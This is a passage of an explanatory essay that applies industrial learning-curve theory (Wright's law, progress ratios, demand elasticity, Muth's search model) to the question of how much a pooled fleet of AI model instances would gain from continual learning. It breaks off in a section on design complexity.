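# Learning Curves and Pooled AI Experience: What a Fixed Gain per Doubling Implies

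## What is a learning curve, and what would it mean for AI systems to pool experience?

A learning curve relates performance to accumulated experience. Performance can mean cost per unit, labour hours per unit, or error rate. Experience means all the work done so far, in units, tasks or hours, rather than the current rate of work. It is usually called cumulative experience or, in a factory, cumulative output. The idea of a learning curve for individuals goes back to about 1900. In industrial learning curves, which describe whole plants and firms, cost per unit often falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Lapré's *Inside the Learning Curve* describes the general pattern in organisations as improvement with operating experience "at a decreasing rate".

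Learning curves now bear on a dispute about AI because a company can run thousands or millions of copies of one trained model at once. If the copies learned from their work and shared what they learned, the model would gather experience far faster than any person or firm can. The value of that experience would depend on the shape of the curve. If each doubling of experience brings a fixed gain, going from one task to a million brings only about twenty of those gains.

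### Wright's airplanes

Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the industrial finding in 1936 in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He had been studying how cost varies with quantity since 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), a US Air Force thesis on the history of the method. Wright plotted cost against the sequence number of the airplane. The points fell steeply and then flattened on ordinary axes, but they lay close to a straight line when he made both axes logarithmic. His data were limited, with one series ending before 150 airplanes and the other before 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*.

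A straight line on doubly logarithmic paper is a power law:

cost of unit Q = C₁ × Q^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative output, and b is the learning exponent. Doubling Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), whatever Q was beforehand. This factor is called the progress ratio, and engineers name curves by it. An "80% curve" cuts the cost by 20% per doubling, and its exponent is −log 0.8 / log 2, or about 0.322. Eighty per cent became the standard figure for aircraft assembly. Hirschmann (1964) explained to managers in *Profit from the Learning Curve* that on this curve the eighth plane needs 80% of the labour of the fourth, and the hundredth needs 80% of the labour of the fiftieth.

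If the first unit takes 100 hours on an 80% curve, unit 2 takes 80 hours, unit 4 takes 64 and unit 8 takes 51.2. After ten doublings, unit 1,024 takes 10.7 hours. After twenty, unit 1,048,576 takes 1.15 hours, about 1.2% of the original time. Each doubling cuts the time per unit by the same percentage, but it saves fewer hours and requires more units than the one before. The first doubling saves 20 hours per unit and requires one extra unit, while the twentieth saves about 17 minutes and requires more than half a million. On this curve, cumulative output must grow about 8.6 times to halve the time per unit.

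Published learning percentages can refer to either of two versions of the law. Wright's law was about the average cost of all airplanes built up to a given point, and J. R. Crawford, who worked with data from the Second World War, later restated it for the individual unit. Cost estimators still use both versions, and the cost guide of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives a page to each, *Unit Formulation* and *Cumulative Average Formulation*. If the first airplane takes 100 hours and the curve is again 80%, the first two airplanes average 80 hours in Wright's version, or 160 in total, so the second takes 60. In Crawford's version the second takes 80. Over long runs the two versions give parallel lines on logarithmic paper, with the same exponent, so the difference matters mostly for the level of cost. The figures below use Crawford's version.

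Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright listed several causes: workmen become more proficient, design changes interrupt them less often, the cost of setting up machines spreads over more units, and better tooling lets the firm use less skilled labour. Only the first is practice in the ordinary sense, which is why Colasuonno preferred the term "progress curve". If much of the saving on an airframe came from jigs and longer production runs, 80% is a poor guess at what a worker, human or artificial, gains from practice alone.

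The best-documented wartime case has the same problem. Between September 1941 and August 1944, the direct labour needed to build one B-17 bomber at Boeing's main plant in Seattle fell from 142,837 hours to 15,316. Mishina fitted Wright's formula to the monthly figures and got a saving of 27.9% per doubling. The fit was good by the usual statistical measure, but he did not trust the number. The plant's monthly output rose together with its cumulative output for most of the period, so a regression cannot easily separate learning from the gains of larger scale. And when Boeing wound the programme down, the hours per airframe rose again, to 21,357 in December 1944, whereas a pure Wright curve can never turn upwards as cumulative output grows.

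Wright himself did not extend a single percentage indefinitely either. Colasuonno notes that Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Extending an 80% curve to a million units is therefore an extrapolation that shows what the formula implies but is much weaker as a forecast.

### Three shapes that look alike

"Diminishing returns to experience" fits at least three different curves, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

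In a power law, each doubling removes a fixed percentage of the remaining cost. In a logarithmic curve, each doubling removes a fixed number of points, so the twentieth doubling removes as much as the first. In an exponential approach to a limit, each additional unit, rather than each doubling, closes a fixed share of the gap between the present cost and a floor.

The table starts all three curves at 100. The power law is an 80% curve. The logarithmic curve loses 4 points per doubling. The exponential curve has a floor of 20, and each unit closes about 0.1% of the remaining gap to that floor. These parameters are only for illustration, and the logarithmic and exponential curves end at almost the same value by coincidence.

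| Cumulative units | Doublings | Power law | Logarithmic | Exponential approach to a floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 47.7 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 22.7 | 73.4 | 92.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 60.1 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 46.8 | 20.0 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 2.5 | 33.6 | 20.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1.2 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Most of the visible fall in the power law comes early, with more than half the cost gone by the tenth unit. The exponential curve hardly moves for the first hundred units, drops quickly between a hundred and ten thousand, and then stops. In the last two rows, the logarithmic curve is still falling as strongly as ever. The cost on the power law also more than halves between 100,000 units and a million, though on ordinary graph paper it would seem to have stopped falling.

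Each shape also has problems at the extremes. The logarithmic curve in the table reaches zero near unit 33.5 million and then goes negative, which a cost cannot do. It suits scores and ratings better, though not close to the maximum score. On his blog, the manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin makes a similar case for the power law by elimination. A straight-line decline leads to negative costs, and an exponential decline to zero would let a firm produce an infinite quantity for a finite sum. He argues that a power law avoids both problems. This requires an exponent below 1, meaning a saving of less than 50% per doubling, and all the curves mentioned so far meet that condition. An exponential decline to a floor above zero also avoids both problems, so his argument doesn't establish which of the two a real process will follow.

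People often describe the gains from a power law as "logarithmic", which is right in one sense. Under Wright's formula, the logarithm of cost falls linearly with the logarithm of experience, so the number of times cost halves is proportional to the number of times experience doubles. On an 80% curve, halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings of experience. Cost therefore falls slowly, by the same ratio with each doubling, and each halving takes more additional experience than the last.

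Performance on a learning curve grows faster than logarithmically. On the 80% curve, output per hour, the inverse of cost, rises by 25% per doubling of experience. These gains compound, so after a million units a worker produces about 85 times as much per hour as at the start. If each doubling instead added 25% of the starting level, growth would be logarithmic and the worker would produce about 6 times as much. "Logarithmic gains" can thus refer to an 85-fold or a 6-fold improvement from the same amount of experience and the same 25% gain at the first doubling.

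### Instances, fleets and pooled learning

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and a fleet is all the instances of one model working at the same time. Continual learning is lasting improvement that an AI system gains from its own use after release. Pooled learning is continual learning in which what one instance learns at work becomes available to all the others.

Whether AI instances pool their experience determines which number belongs on the horizontal axis. If a thousand instances each complete ten jobs and learn separately, each has ten jobs' experience and, on the 80% curve in the table, works at 47.7% of the starting cost. If they pool everything, each has the experience of 10,000 jobs, and the cost falls to 5.2%. This calculation is generous to pooling because it counts 10,000 jobs done side by side as equal to 10,000 done in sequence, but it shows why pooling attracts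 so much attention. Human firms also pool experience through manuals, training and conversation, but they cannot copy one employee's skill into another.

Today's models fall short at the first step. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, described the gap in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and judged the models "5/10" at them. His complaint was that they didn't improve with use. A model could pick up his taste after a few corrections, but it lost that understanding by the end of the session. He thinks written notes preserve too little of it. He compares this to a saxophone class in which each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the next student reads notes on the mistakes before trying to play Charlie Parker cold. He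 found that even a coding assistant would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the automatic summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

Some commentators think the gap is less deep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought that much of it came down to effort, because users could supply curated examples, memory files and small add-on sets of trained weights, and could write the reason for an optimisation into the code. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, thought the gap existed because current systems judge their own success less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt. He saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. Both commentators accepted that the shortfall in 2025 was real, and the disagreement was about how hard it would be to remove.

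### Patel's three essays

Patel has returned to pooled learning twice since then, and his emphasis has moved each time.

In his June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", he was sceptical about the next few years. If AI progress stopped that day, he wrote, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away, because systems that cannot build up context cannot work as employees. He expected much larger effects once AIs can learn on the job, because they can then combine what they learn across all their copies, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He thought such a system might become a superintelligence quite rapidly with no further progress in algorithms, and that the result could look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as humans do, for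 any white-collar work, by 2032.

The replies mostly concerned dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, put the probability at 50% by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then. He also expected a less tidy route, in which developers add a fine-tuning run on fresh data, including data from real jobs, every week and eventually every day. Greenblatt addressed the explosion more directly, noting that the rise to superintelligence might not be rapid if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computation. That objection is easy to overlook because experience is the only input in Wright's formula, which leaves out the computation needed to learn from it.

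In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still imagined billions of human-like intelligences that copy and merge what they learn. He passed on a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. But he no longer expected "runaway gains" for whoever got there first. He expected continual learning to arrive in stages, with human-level ability perhaps five to ten years off, and rival laboratories to soon copy each partial success. He noted that earlier supposed flywheels, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done very little to reduce competition.

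He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from deployment, and the next thousand less. He doubted that consulting has so many rare situations that the millionth instance would see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. He would not be surprised if the gains followed a power law "with respect to the number of instances deployed", and elsewhere in the essay he called a power law "as weak as exponential growth is strong".

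That passage combines two ideas. The gains stop if consultants run out of new situations, as in the right-hand column of the table, but continue if the gains follow a power law. Nobody has measured a learning curve for AI consultants, but the arithmetic can be illustrated with an 80% curve and instances that each add an equal amount of experience. The first thousand instances cut the cost to 10.8% of its starting value, and the next thousand cut it to 8.7%. The remaining 998,000 of a million cut it to 1.2%, a further improvement of more than sevenfold. The millionth instance alone contributes almost nothing, as Patel supposed. His question about it is therefore a good reason to doubt that one extra copy matters, but a much weaker reason to doubt that large fleets do.

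A reader's comment beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argued that a collective of AI agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person to master a skill and still master it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. With 20,000 copies and perfect pooling, the collective would master the skill twenty times as fast as a person. The commenter added that this method would not work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

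The third essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, dates from the summer of 2026. It repeats the saxophone class analogy, and models still pass written notes from session to session, but most of the essay is about competition between companies. Patel writes that when deployment becomes part of training, "the returns to being ahead will accelerate", because the best model attracts more users and harder work, and the feedback improves it further. Laboratories would therefore feel pressure to release their strongest models early. His example is Anthropic's model Mythos, which by his account the company used internally from February 2026 and released to the public only in June. Under continual learning, such a delay would give a competitor four months of experience. He also predicts a "clear moat" for the leading laboratories, whereas in December he expected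 competition to stay fierce.

Patel does not return to December's diminishing returns, and the two positions are only partly compatible. If two laboratories share a power law, the one with twice the cumulative experience has a 20% lower cost, whether they have done a thousand jobs or a billion. The leader's advantage depends on the ratio between the two, so it widens only if the leader's share of all use keeps growing. Patel assumes that it will, since users go where the model is better. In December he had cited evidence against that assumption, as the top three companies changed places every month or so with others close behind. His new argument in 2026 is that changing providers would be like replacing an employee who has months of knowledge of the firm with a new one.

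This switching cost comes from learning that stays with one customer, whereas the accelerating return to the leader needs learning that reaches every customer. Patel acknowledges that updating one user's weights differs from merging many such versions back into the main model. Hardware serves models efficiently only when it handles many requests to the same weights at once, more than 2,400 for one large model by his rough estimate, and a single user with personal weights might need a hundred times as much computation. He concludes that personal weights will favour large organisations. By the same figures, a laboratory would also have a reason to keep most customers on one common model, which is where pooled learning would have to end up. He says that merging may be the harder technical problem and that "in due time that too will be solved", but gives no reason to expect it.

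## How much would a million pooled instances gain, and how soon?

Suppose that Wright's law holds exactly at any level of experience, that a fleet pools everything its instances learn, and that work done side by side counts in full as experience, as in the earlier pooling example. The fleet's gain can then be calculated from the progress ratio, how much experience the fleet starts with, and, most importantly, how the fleet's size changes. The fleet may stay the same size, grow by a steady percentage every year, or grow because cheaper work brings in more customers.

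### A fleet of fixed size

A hypothetical consulting firm has 2,000 staff with ten years of experience each, or 20,000 worker-years in total. It hands their work to a million instances of one model, which start out exactly as good as the staff, work at a human pace and never stop. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so each instance does the work of about 4.4 people. Together they gain about 4.4 million worker-years of experience in a year.

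The pool needs only 40 hours to do as much work as the firm has done in its whole history. On an 80% curve, that first doubling of experience cuts the cost of a task by 20%. The next doubling takes 80 hours and the one after that 160. The cost falls to 59% of its starting value after a week and 39% after thirty days. After a year, experience has grown 220-fold, or by 7.8 doublings, and the cost is down to 18%.

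In the second year the fleet does the same amount of work again, which is only one more doubling, so the cost falls by a further 20%. It falls by 12% in the third year and by about 3% in the tenth, when it reaches 8.4% of the starting value. The general formula is:

cost after t years ÷ starting cost = (1 + W × t / E)^(−b)

W is the number of worker-years the fleet works in a year, and E is the experience it starts with. Once W × t is much larger than E, the cost falls in year t by a fraction of roughly b/t. On an 80% curve, that is about 1% in year thirty. With a fixed fleet, the cost therefore drops sharply in the first months, then keeps falling more slowly each year.

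The table repeats the calculation for progress ratios other than 80%, with the same firm and the same million instances.

| Progress ratio | Cost after 1 year | Fall during year 2 | Fall during year 10 | Cost after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 67% | 5% | 0.8% | 57% |
| 90% | 44% | 10% | 1.6% | 31% |
| 80% | 18% | 20% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| 70% | 6.2% | 30% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 1.9% | 40% | 7.5% | 0.3% |

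Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite a survey by Dutton and Thomas (1984) in which the vast majority of savings per doubling were between 5% and 40%. They add that the costs of minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no significant fall over the long run. We don't know which curve consulting follows, but within the 5% to 40% range, its cost after one year could be anywhere from 2% to 67% of the starting value.

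Fleet size matters less than one might expect, because ten times as many instances add only 3.3 doublings of experience. Ten million instances would cut the cost to 8.4% of its initial level in one year, while a million would take ten years. A hundred thousand would cut it to 36% in the first year. An instance that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten instances working at human speed.

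The gain also depends on whether the million instances share one pool. If four laboratories ran 250,000 each and shared nothing, each would reach 27% after a year instead of 18%. Way and colleagues study this trade-off in clean energy, where an investor can spread money over several technologies to hedge against failure or concentrate it so that one of them improves quickly. They find that when the learning feedback is strong, putting most of the money into either of two technologies is better than splitting it more evenly.

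The starting figure of 20,000 worker-years does a lot of work in this example. Mercure (2012), in *FTT:Power*, a model of the world's electricity industry, writes Wright's law in a form that makes the reason plain:

change in cost = −b × (cost / cumulative output) × additional output

The same additional output lowers the cost less when the existing total is larger, so new technologies gain more than mature ones from identical sales. If the fleet inherited the experience of a whole profession, say a million consultants with twenty years each, rather than that of one firm, its first year would add only 22% to a stock of 20 million worker-years, and the cost would fall by 6%. A model trained on a profession's textbooks and case studies arguably starts with part of that stock. The jump in year one therefore assumes that each firm has had to learn mostly by itself, and that the profession's experience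 isn't already in common use.

Starting with little skill, however, delays the fleet only slightly. If the instances began as complete novices on the firm's own learning curve, they would match its staff after the same 40 hours.

### A fleet that grows at a steady rate

A laboratory with a useful product would add instances. If the fleet doubles every year, its cumulative experience soon doubles every year too, because the most recent work makes up most of the total. On an 80% curve, the saving is then 20% a year for as long as the fleet keeps growing at that pace. If the fleet doubles every six months, the saving is 36% a year.

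In symbols, let cumulative experience grow as Q = Q₀ × e^(rt), where r is its growth rate. Putting this into Wright's formula gives

cost = C₀ × e^(−brt)

where C₀ is the cost at the start. Cost is a power law in experience and, at the same time, an exponential in calendar time, with a yearly rate of b × r.

If the consulting firm starts with a million instances and the number doubles every year, the cost falls to 16% of its starting value in the first year. It falls by a further 30% in the second year and 24% in the third, and the yearly reduction then approaches 20%. After ten years the cost is 1.7% of its starting value, compared with 8.4% for the fixed fleet. By then the fleet would have about a billion instances. The yearly reductions no longer shrink towards zero, but only because the laboratory keeps doubling its hardware.

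Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit Sahal (1979) with first pointing out this equivalence. It also works in reverse. If cost falls at a steady rate μ and cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, whatever the causes, a plot of one against the other gives a perfect Wright curve with exponent μ/r. For example, over 41 years of data, the price of solar panels fell at a continuous rate of 12.1% a year while cumulative output grew at 31.8%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.381, and Lafond and colleagues directly estimated an exponent of 0.380, which is a saving of 23% per doubling.

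Two competing laws therefore describe the same history. Wright's law relates cost to experience, while what Lafond and colleagues call Moore's law, after the steady improvement of computer chips, relates it to time, with cost falling by a constant percentage each year.

They compared the two laws as forecasting tools on 51 products and technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They used hindcasting. For every possible starting date, they fitted each law to six years of past data, forecast costs for up to twenty later years, and checked the forecasts against what had happened. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the true later production figures, which nobody would have had at the time. When one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. The advantage of Wright's law was clearest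 at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare, and the team put little weight on it.

They explain that cumulative output grows smoothly because adding up yearly production averages out its jumps. By their approximate formula, when production grows at 10% a year, the growth of cumulative output fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of production. This makes the effect of cumulative output hard to distinguish from the effect of time. Wright's law could prove superior only where production growth varied a great deal, and in these industries it mostly didn't.

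A million pooled instances would increase experience 220-fold in a single year. If solar's cost depended only on experience, an increase that large would cut it to 13% of its starting value. If it depended only on time, it would fall by 11% that year regardless of the extra experience. Both laws fit the solar record about equally well. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal relationship is not.

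Some evidence suggests that experience and the passage of time both lower costs. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, report a later result by Lafond and others on American military products in the Second World War, when output surged for reasons that had little to do with price. Experience and an independent time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in cost. If the same held for the consulting firm, half of the improvement in its 80% curve would come from the passage of time, and the true learning curve would be an 89% curve. The fleet's cost after a year would then be 42% rather than 18%, before counting any reduction from the passage of time. Singh and colleagues give more weight to time. They point to technologies that kept improving exponentially although the number of patents, a measure of effort, did not grow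 exponentially.

Matt Clancy, in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, explains how a learning curve can appear where nobody learns anything. Suppose cost falls by a constant percentage every year because of outside science, and demand has a constant elasticity, so that each 1% fall in price always raises sales by the same percentage. Sales then grow exponentially because the price is falling, cumulative output grows with them, and cost plotted against cumulative output is a straight line on log-log axes. The curve's exponent is 1 divided by the elasticity, so an elasticity of 3.1 would produce an 80% curve. Scaling up production would not lower the cost, though, because the decline comes from outside science.

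Clancy adds that Nordhaus (2014) worked out the mixed case, which combines true learning, outside progress and growth in demand. The result is again a straight line, but its slope can greatly overstate the learning. If the true saving is 10% per doubling, outside progress is 3% a year, the elasticity of demand is 1, and demand would grow by 6% a year at a constant price, the plot shows a saving of about 26% per doubling. A company that planned a million-instance fleet around a rate fitted to its own sales records would expect far too large a gain.

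### A fleet that grows because the work gets cheaper

Someone has to keep paying for a steadily growing fleet. Learning could make that growth pay for itself, because experience lowers the cost, lower prices attract customers, and the extra work adds experience. A single number determines whether this loop levels off or keeps accelerating. Mercure includes the loop in his electricity model and calls it an "avalanche effect".

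Let the price follow the cost, and let demand have a constant elasticity, written ε. The work done per year is then proportional to cost^(−ε). Wright's law makes cost proportional to Q^(−b). Putting the second into the first, the work done per year, which is the rate at which experience grows, is

dQ/dt = k × Q^(bε)

where k is a constant. Everything turns on the product b × ε. One way to see why is to ask how long each doubling of experience takes compared with the one before. The answer is 2^(1 − bε) times as long.

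If b × ε is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the long run, experience grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1 − bε)), and yearly improvement fades as it does for a fixed fleet, but more slowly. If b × ε equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, so experience grows and cost falls exponentially without any outside growth. If b × ε is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite experience at a finite date. With b × ε at 1.2 and experience initially growing at a rate of 100% a year, that date is five years away.

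No real fleet can grow to infinity, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the formula stopped it, such as a shortage of chips or customers. In Mercure's model the market is finite, so an avalanche ends with one technology replacing another along an S-shaped curve.

Explosive growth therefore requires an elasticity greater than 1/b:

| Progress ratio | Learning exponent b | Elasticity above which growth explodes |
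| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.07 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

On an 80% curve, a 1% price cut would have to bring in more than 3.1% more work, whatever the starting price. Halving the price would have to increase the work more than eightfold.

Even if demand for good, cheap intelligence were unlimited, computing power would constrain growth. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of hardware and can sell everything the hardware produces. Learning makes each task quicker, so the same machines complete more tasks per hour, in proportion to 1/cost, which is proportional to Q^b. The growth equation becomes dQ/dt = k × Q^b, in which the exponent is b alone and demand no longer appears. Growth on fixed hardware is therefore explosive only if b exceeds 1, which requires a progress ratio below 50%, meaning that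 each doubling of experience more than halves the cost.

This version gives the fixed fleet a larger gain than the first calculation did, because it measures experience in tasks completed instead of hours worked. A fleet that gets quicker completes more tasks per hour and so learns faster. On an 80% curve, the consulting firm's cost after one year would be 9.3% of its starting value rather than 18%. It would fall by 28% in the second year and by 5% in the tenth. Which measure is right depends on whether an instance learns from time spent or from cases seen, but the yearly gains shrink under both.

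Savings of more than half per doubling would be outside the usual range. Seven of the 51 products in the data of Lafond and colleagues show savings that large (a fitted exponent above 1). Milk and cars have the highest exponents, but their cumulative output barely doubled over the period, if that, and their figures track performance rather than cost. The team's method of estimating production before the records begin also inflates the exponent for products whose output grows slowly. These seven are poor evidence that any industry learns at an explosive rate.

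Ordinary curves could reach the threshold of 1 if more than one applied at once. Experience might both shorten each task and teach the model to run on less hardware, in which case the two exponents would add. Two 80% curves total only 0.64, but two 70% curves total 1.03. Something like the hardware curve may exist. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, from July 2026, credits the company's models with rewriting low-level chip software, which helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, and with experiments that raised the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%. These are a seller's figures for its own product, though, and they come from models doing engineering research. They don't give the saving per doubling of work done for customers, which the formula needs.

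### How strongly does demand respond to price?

AI companies bill business customers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The most useful price data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that developers use to send requests to hundreds of models from many suppliers.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used these data to estimate how token use responds to price. Better models cost more and also attract more use, so a simple comparison makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The team therefore used only open-source models, which many suppliers host at different prices, to compare suppliers of the same model. Without adjusting for quality differences between models, the estimated elasticity was 0.55. Holding the model fixed raised the estimate to 1.08. Comparing suppliers of one model on the same day,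 while allowing for lasting differences between suppliers, gave 1.11.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for the growth equation. It counts customers who switch from one supplier of a model to another, which adds nothing to the total amount of work done. Some of that switching comes from OpenRouter's own software, which chooses a supplier partly by price. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller. They conclude that the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it, is unlikely to operate in the short run. The paradox requires an elasticity above 1, while explosive learning on an 80% curve requires one above 3.1.

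Other estimates are similar. Lisk (2026) finds an average elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10 on OpenRouter, depending on the assumed size of the potential market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, calls overall demand inelastic because companies pay high prices for critical tasks. It also found some evidence of a Jevons effect, with very cheap, fast models leading people to use them for far more tasks.

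At an elasticity of 1.11, b × ε on an 80% curve is 0.36, and each doubling of experience takes 1.56 times as long as the one before. Explosive growth would require a progress ratio below 54%, which is a bigger saving per doubling than nearly all the curves in the Dutton and Thomas survey show.

Even when the feedback between falling prices and rising demand is too weak to cause runaway growth, it still makes costs fall faster. Suppose that demand would double every year at a constant price because more firms discover uses for AI. Falling prices increase demand further, so experience grows 1/(1 − bε) times as fast as it would at a constant price. With the figures just given, experience doubles 1.56 times a year instead of once, and the cost falls by about 29% a year instead of 20%.

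A sale in the summer of 2026 produced much higher apparent elasticities. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported cuts of roughly 80% for Luna, the cheapest version of the model, and 20% for the mid-range Terra, with no cut for Sol, the most powerful. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, which covers the discounts between 27 July and 14 August, reported that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra and 1.1-fold for Sol. If the discounts matched the list-price cuts, the implied elasticity is about 1.6 for Luna and 7.7 for Terra, though deeper temporary discounts would lower both figures.

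Most of the share that the discounted models gained came from other laboratories, so the sale is weak evidence about the market as a whole, but it matters for a single company. A laboratory that pools its instances' experience learns from every task it wins, including those it takes from a rival. Its private elasticity can therefore be well above 3.1, and for a while its experience could grow explosively even if the total amount of AI work hardly changed. That growth ends when rivals match the price or have no more customers to lose. Patel's 2026 prediction of accelerating returns for the leading laboratory depends on this mechanism. Terra's sale suggests that customers do move quickly when a price drops, but also that they could move away again. By OpenRouter's figures, more than two thirds of the users who tried a discounted model did not stick with it.

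The long-run elasticity may be higher than these estimates for two reasons. First, Demirer and colleagues point out that firms need time to decide whether and how to use AI, so years of falling prices may raise use far more than a few weeks of discounts. They also find that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price paid per token hardly moved because customers kept switching to better models. Second, if learning on the job improves quality as well as cost, it could open up kinds of work that nobody now buys from an AI at any price, and a price elasticity wouldn't capture that. However, all the estimates measure demand for tokens, while the growth equation needs the demand for finished work. Customers may respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them on the same task, in which case a fleet's token count grows faster than its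 experience.

### Past the end of the data

The weakest assumption behind nearly every figure so far is that each doubling of experience brings the same percentage saving, even far beyond any range in which anyone has measured it. The consulting firm's fixed fleet goes through 7.8 doublings in its first year and 11 in ten years, while a fleet that doubles every year goes through 18 in ten years. The firm's own 20,000 worker-years already amount to 14 doublings from its first worker-year.

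Most real industries have a shorter record. Judging by the growth rates that Lafond and colleagues list, about half of their 51 series cover about two doublings of cumulative output or fewer. Only five cover more than ten: memory chips with about 33, transistors with 31, solar panels with 18, hard disks with 16 and laser diodes with 13. The first two show that a roughly constant saving per doubling can last through thirty doublings. But all five are electronic devices whose makers spent heavily on research throughout, and Wright's formula doesn't account for that research.

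The consulting fleet would also double its cumulative output faster than any series in the set. Laser diodes, the fastest, doubled about 1.2 times a year, while the fleet would double nearly eight times in its first year. Whatever part of past savings came from outside research, new equipment or better materials would have far less time to build up between doublings.

The results are also very sensitive to a bend in the curve, like the bends in Wright's own curve for total cost. Suppose the fleet's cost falls 20% with each of its first four doublings, which take 25 days, and 5% with each later one. The cost after a year is then 34% of the starting value instead of 18%, and after ten years it is 28% instead of 8.4%.

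## Why does improvement so often follow a power law?

Whether a fixed saving per doubling would continue beyond the measured range depends on what produces it. Wright's formula summarises the data without explaining it. Theorists have since derived the same curve from random search among methods, from the rarity of unusual situations, and from averaging over learners who differ. These mechanisms would behave differently in a fleet of a million pooled instances.

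### Searching at random for a cheaper method

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, argued that earlier theories either disagreed with the main facts or assumed what they set out to explain. In his theory, a firm tries methods at random from a fixed population of technological possibilities and keeps the cheapest one it has found. Costs fall because the firm tries more methods, not because anyone becomes more skilful.

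In the simplest case, a method can cost anything between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Then t random tries are t points scattered on a line of length 1, and they cut the line into t + 1 gaps. All the gaps have the same average length. The cheapest method sits at the end of the first gap, so its average cost is

cost after t tries = 1 / (1 + t)

After nine tries the cost is 0.1, and after ninety-nine it is 0.01. In the long run each doubling of tries halves the cost, which is a 50% learning curve.

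McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) derive the same result another way in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. If the current cost is c, the next try is cheaper with probability c, and a successful try cuts the cost to c/2 on average. The expected fall per try is therefore c²/2, which makes the cost after t tries shrink in proportion to 1/t. Gains slow because successes become rarer as the cost drops, even though each success still halves the cost on average.

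The best of t tries is equally likely to be any one of them, so the latest try succeeds in setting a new record with probability 1/t. A thousand tries produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce about 14.4. Each doubling of tries adds about 0.7 of a record. These numbers don't depend on how the costs are distributed.

The distribution of costs determines how much each record lowers the best cost so far. McNerney and colleagues assume that the share of methods costing less than c is proportional to c^γ, where a higher γ (gamma) means that cheap methods are harder to find. After t tries, only about one method in t costs less than the best one found, so c^γ is roughly proportional to 1/t and the cost falls as t^(−1/γ).

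This argument depends only on the low-cost end of the distribution. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) restates Muth's condition in general form: near the lowest possible cost, the share of methods within a given distance of that limit must shrink as a power of the distance. If the limit is above zero, the power law applies only to the part of the cost above it, and the total cost levels off. Other distributions give other curves. If the logarithm of cost followed a bell curve, the lowest cost found in t tries would fall more slowly than any power law, and each doubling would save a slightly smaller percentage than the one before.

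Muth noted that his theory also fits some features of real records that a straight line on a log-log plot misses. Improvement often starts more slowly than the later trend suggests, it comes irregularly, and it eventually stops.

### Why complex designs improve slowly

Most products have many parts, and changing one part affects others. McNerney and colleagues represented a design as a set of components, each of which affects d components, including itself, and called d the connectivity. In each attempt, the model picks a component at random and draws new costs for the d components it affects. The model keeps the change only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones.

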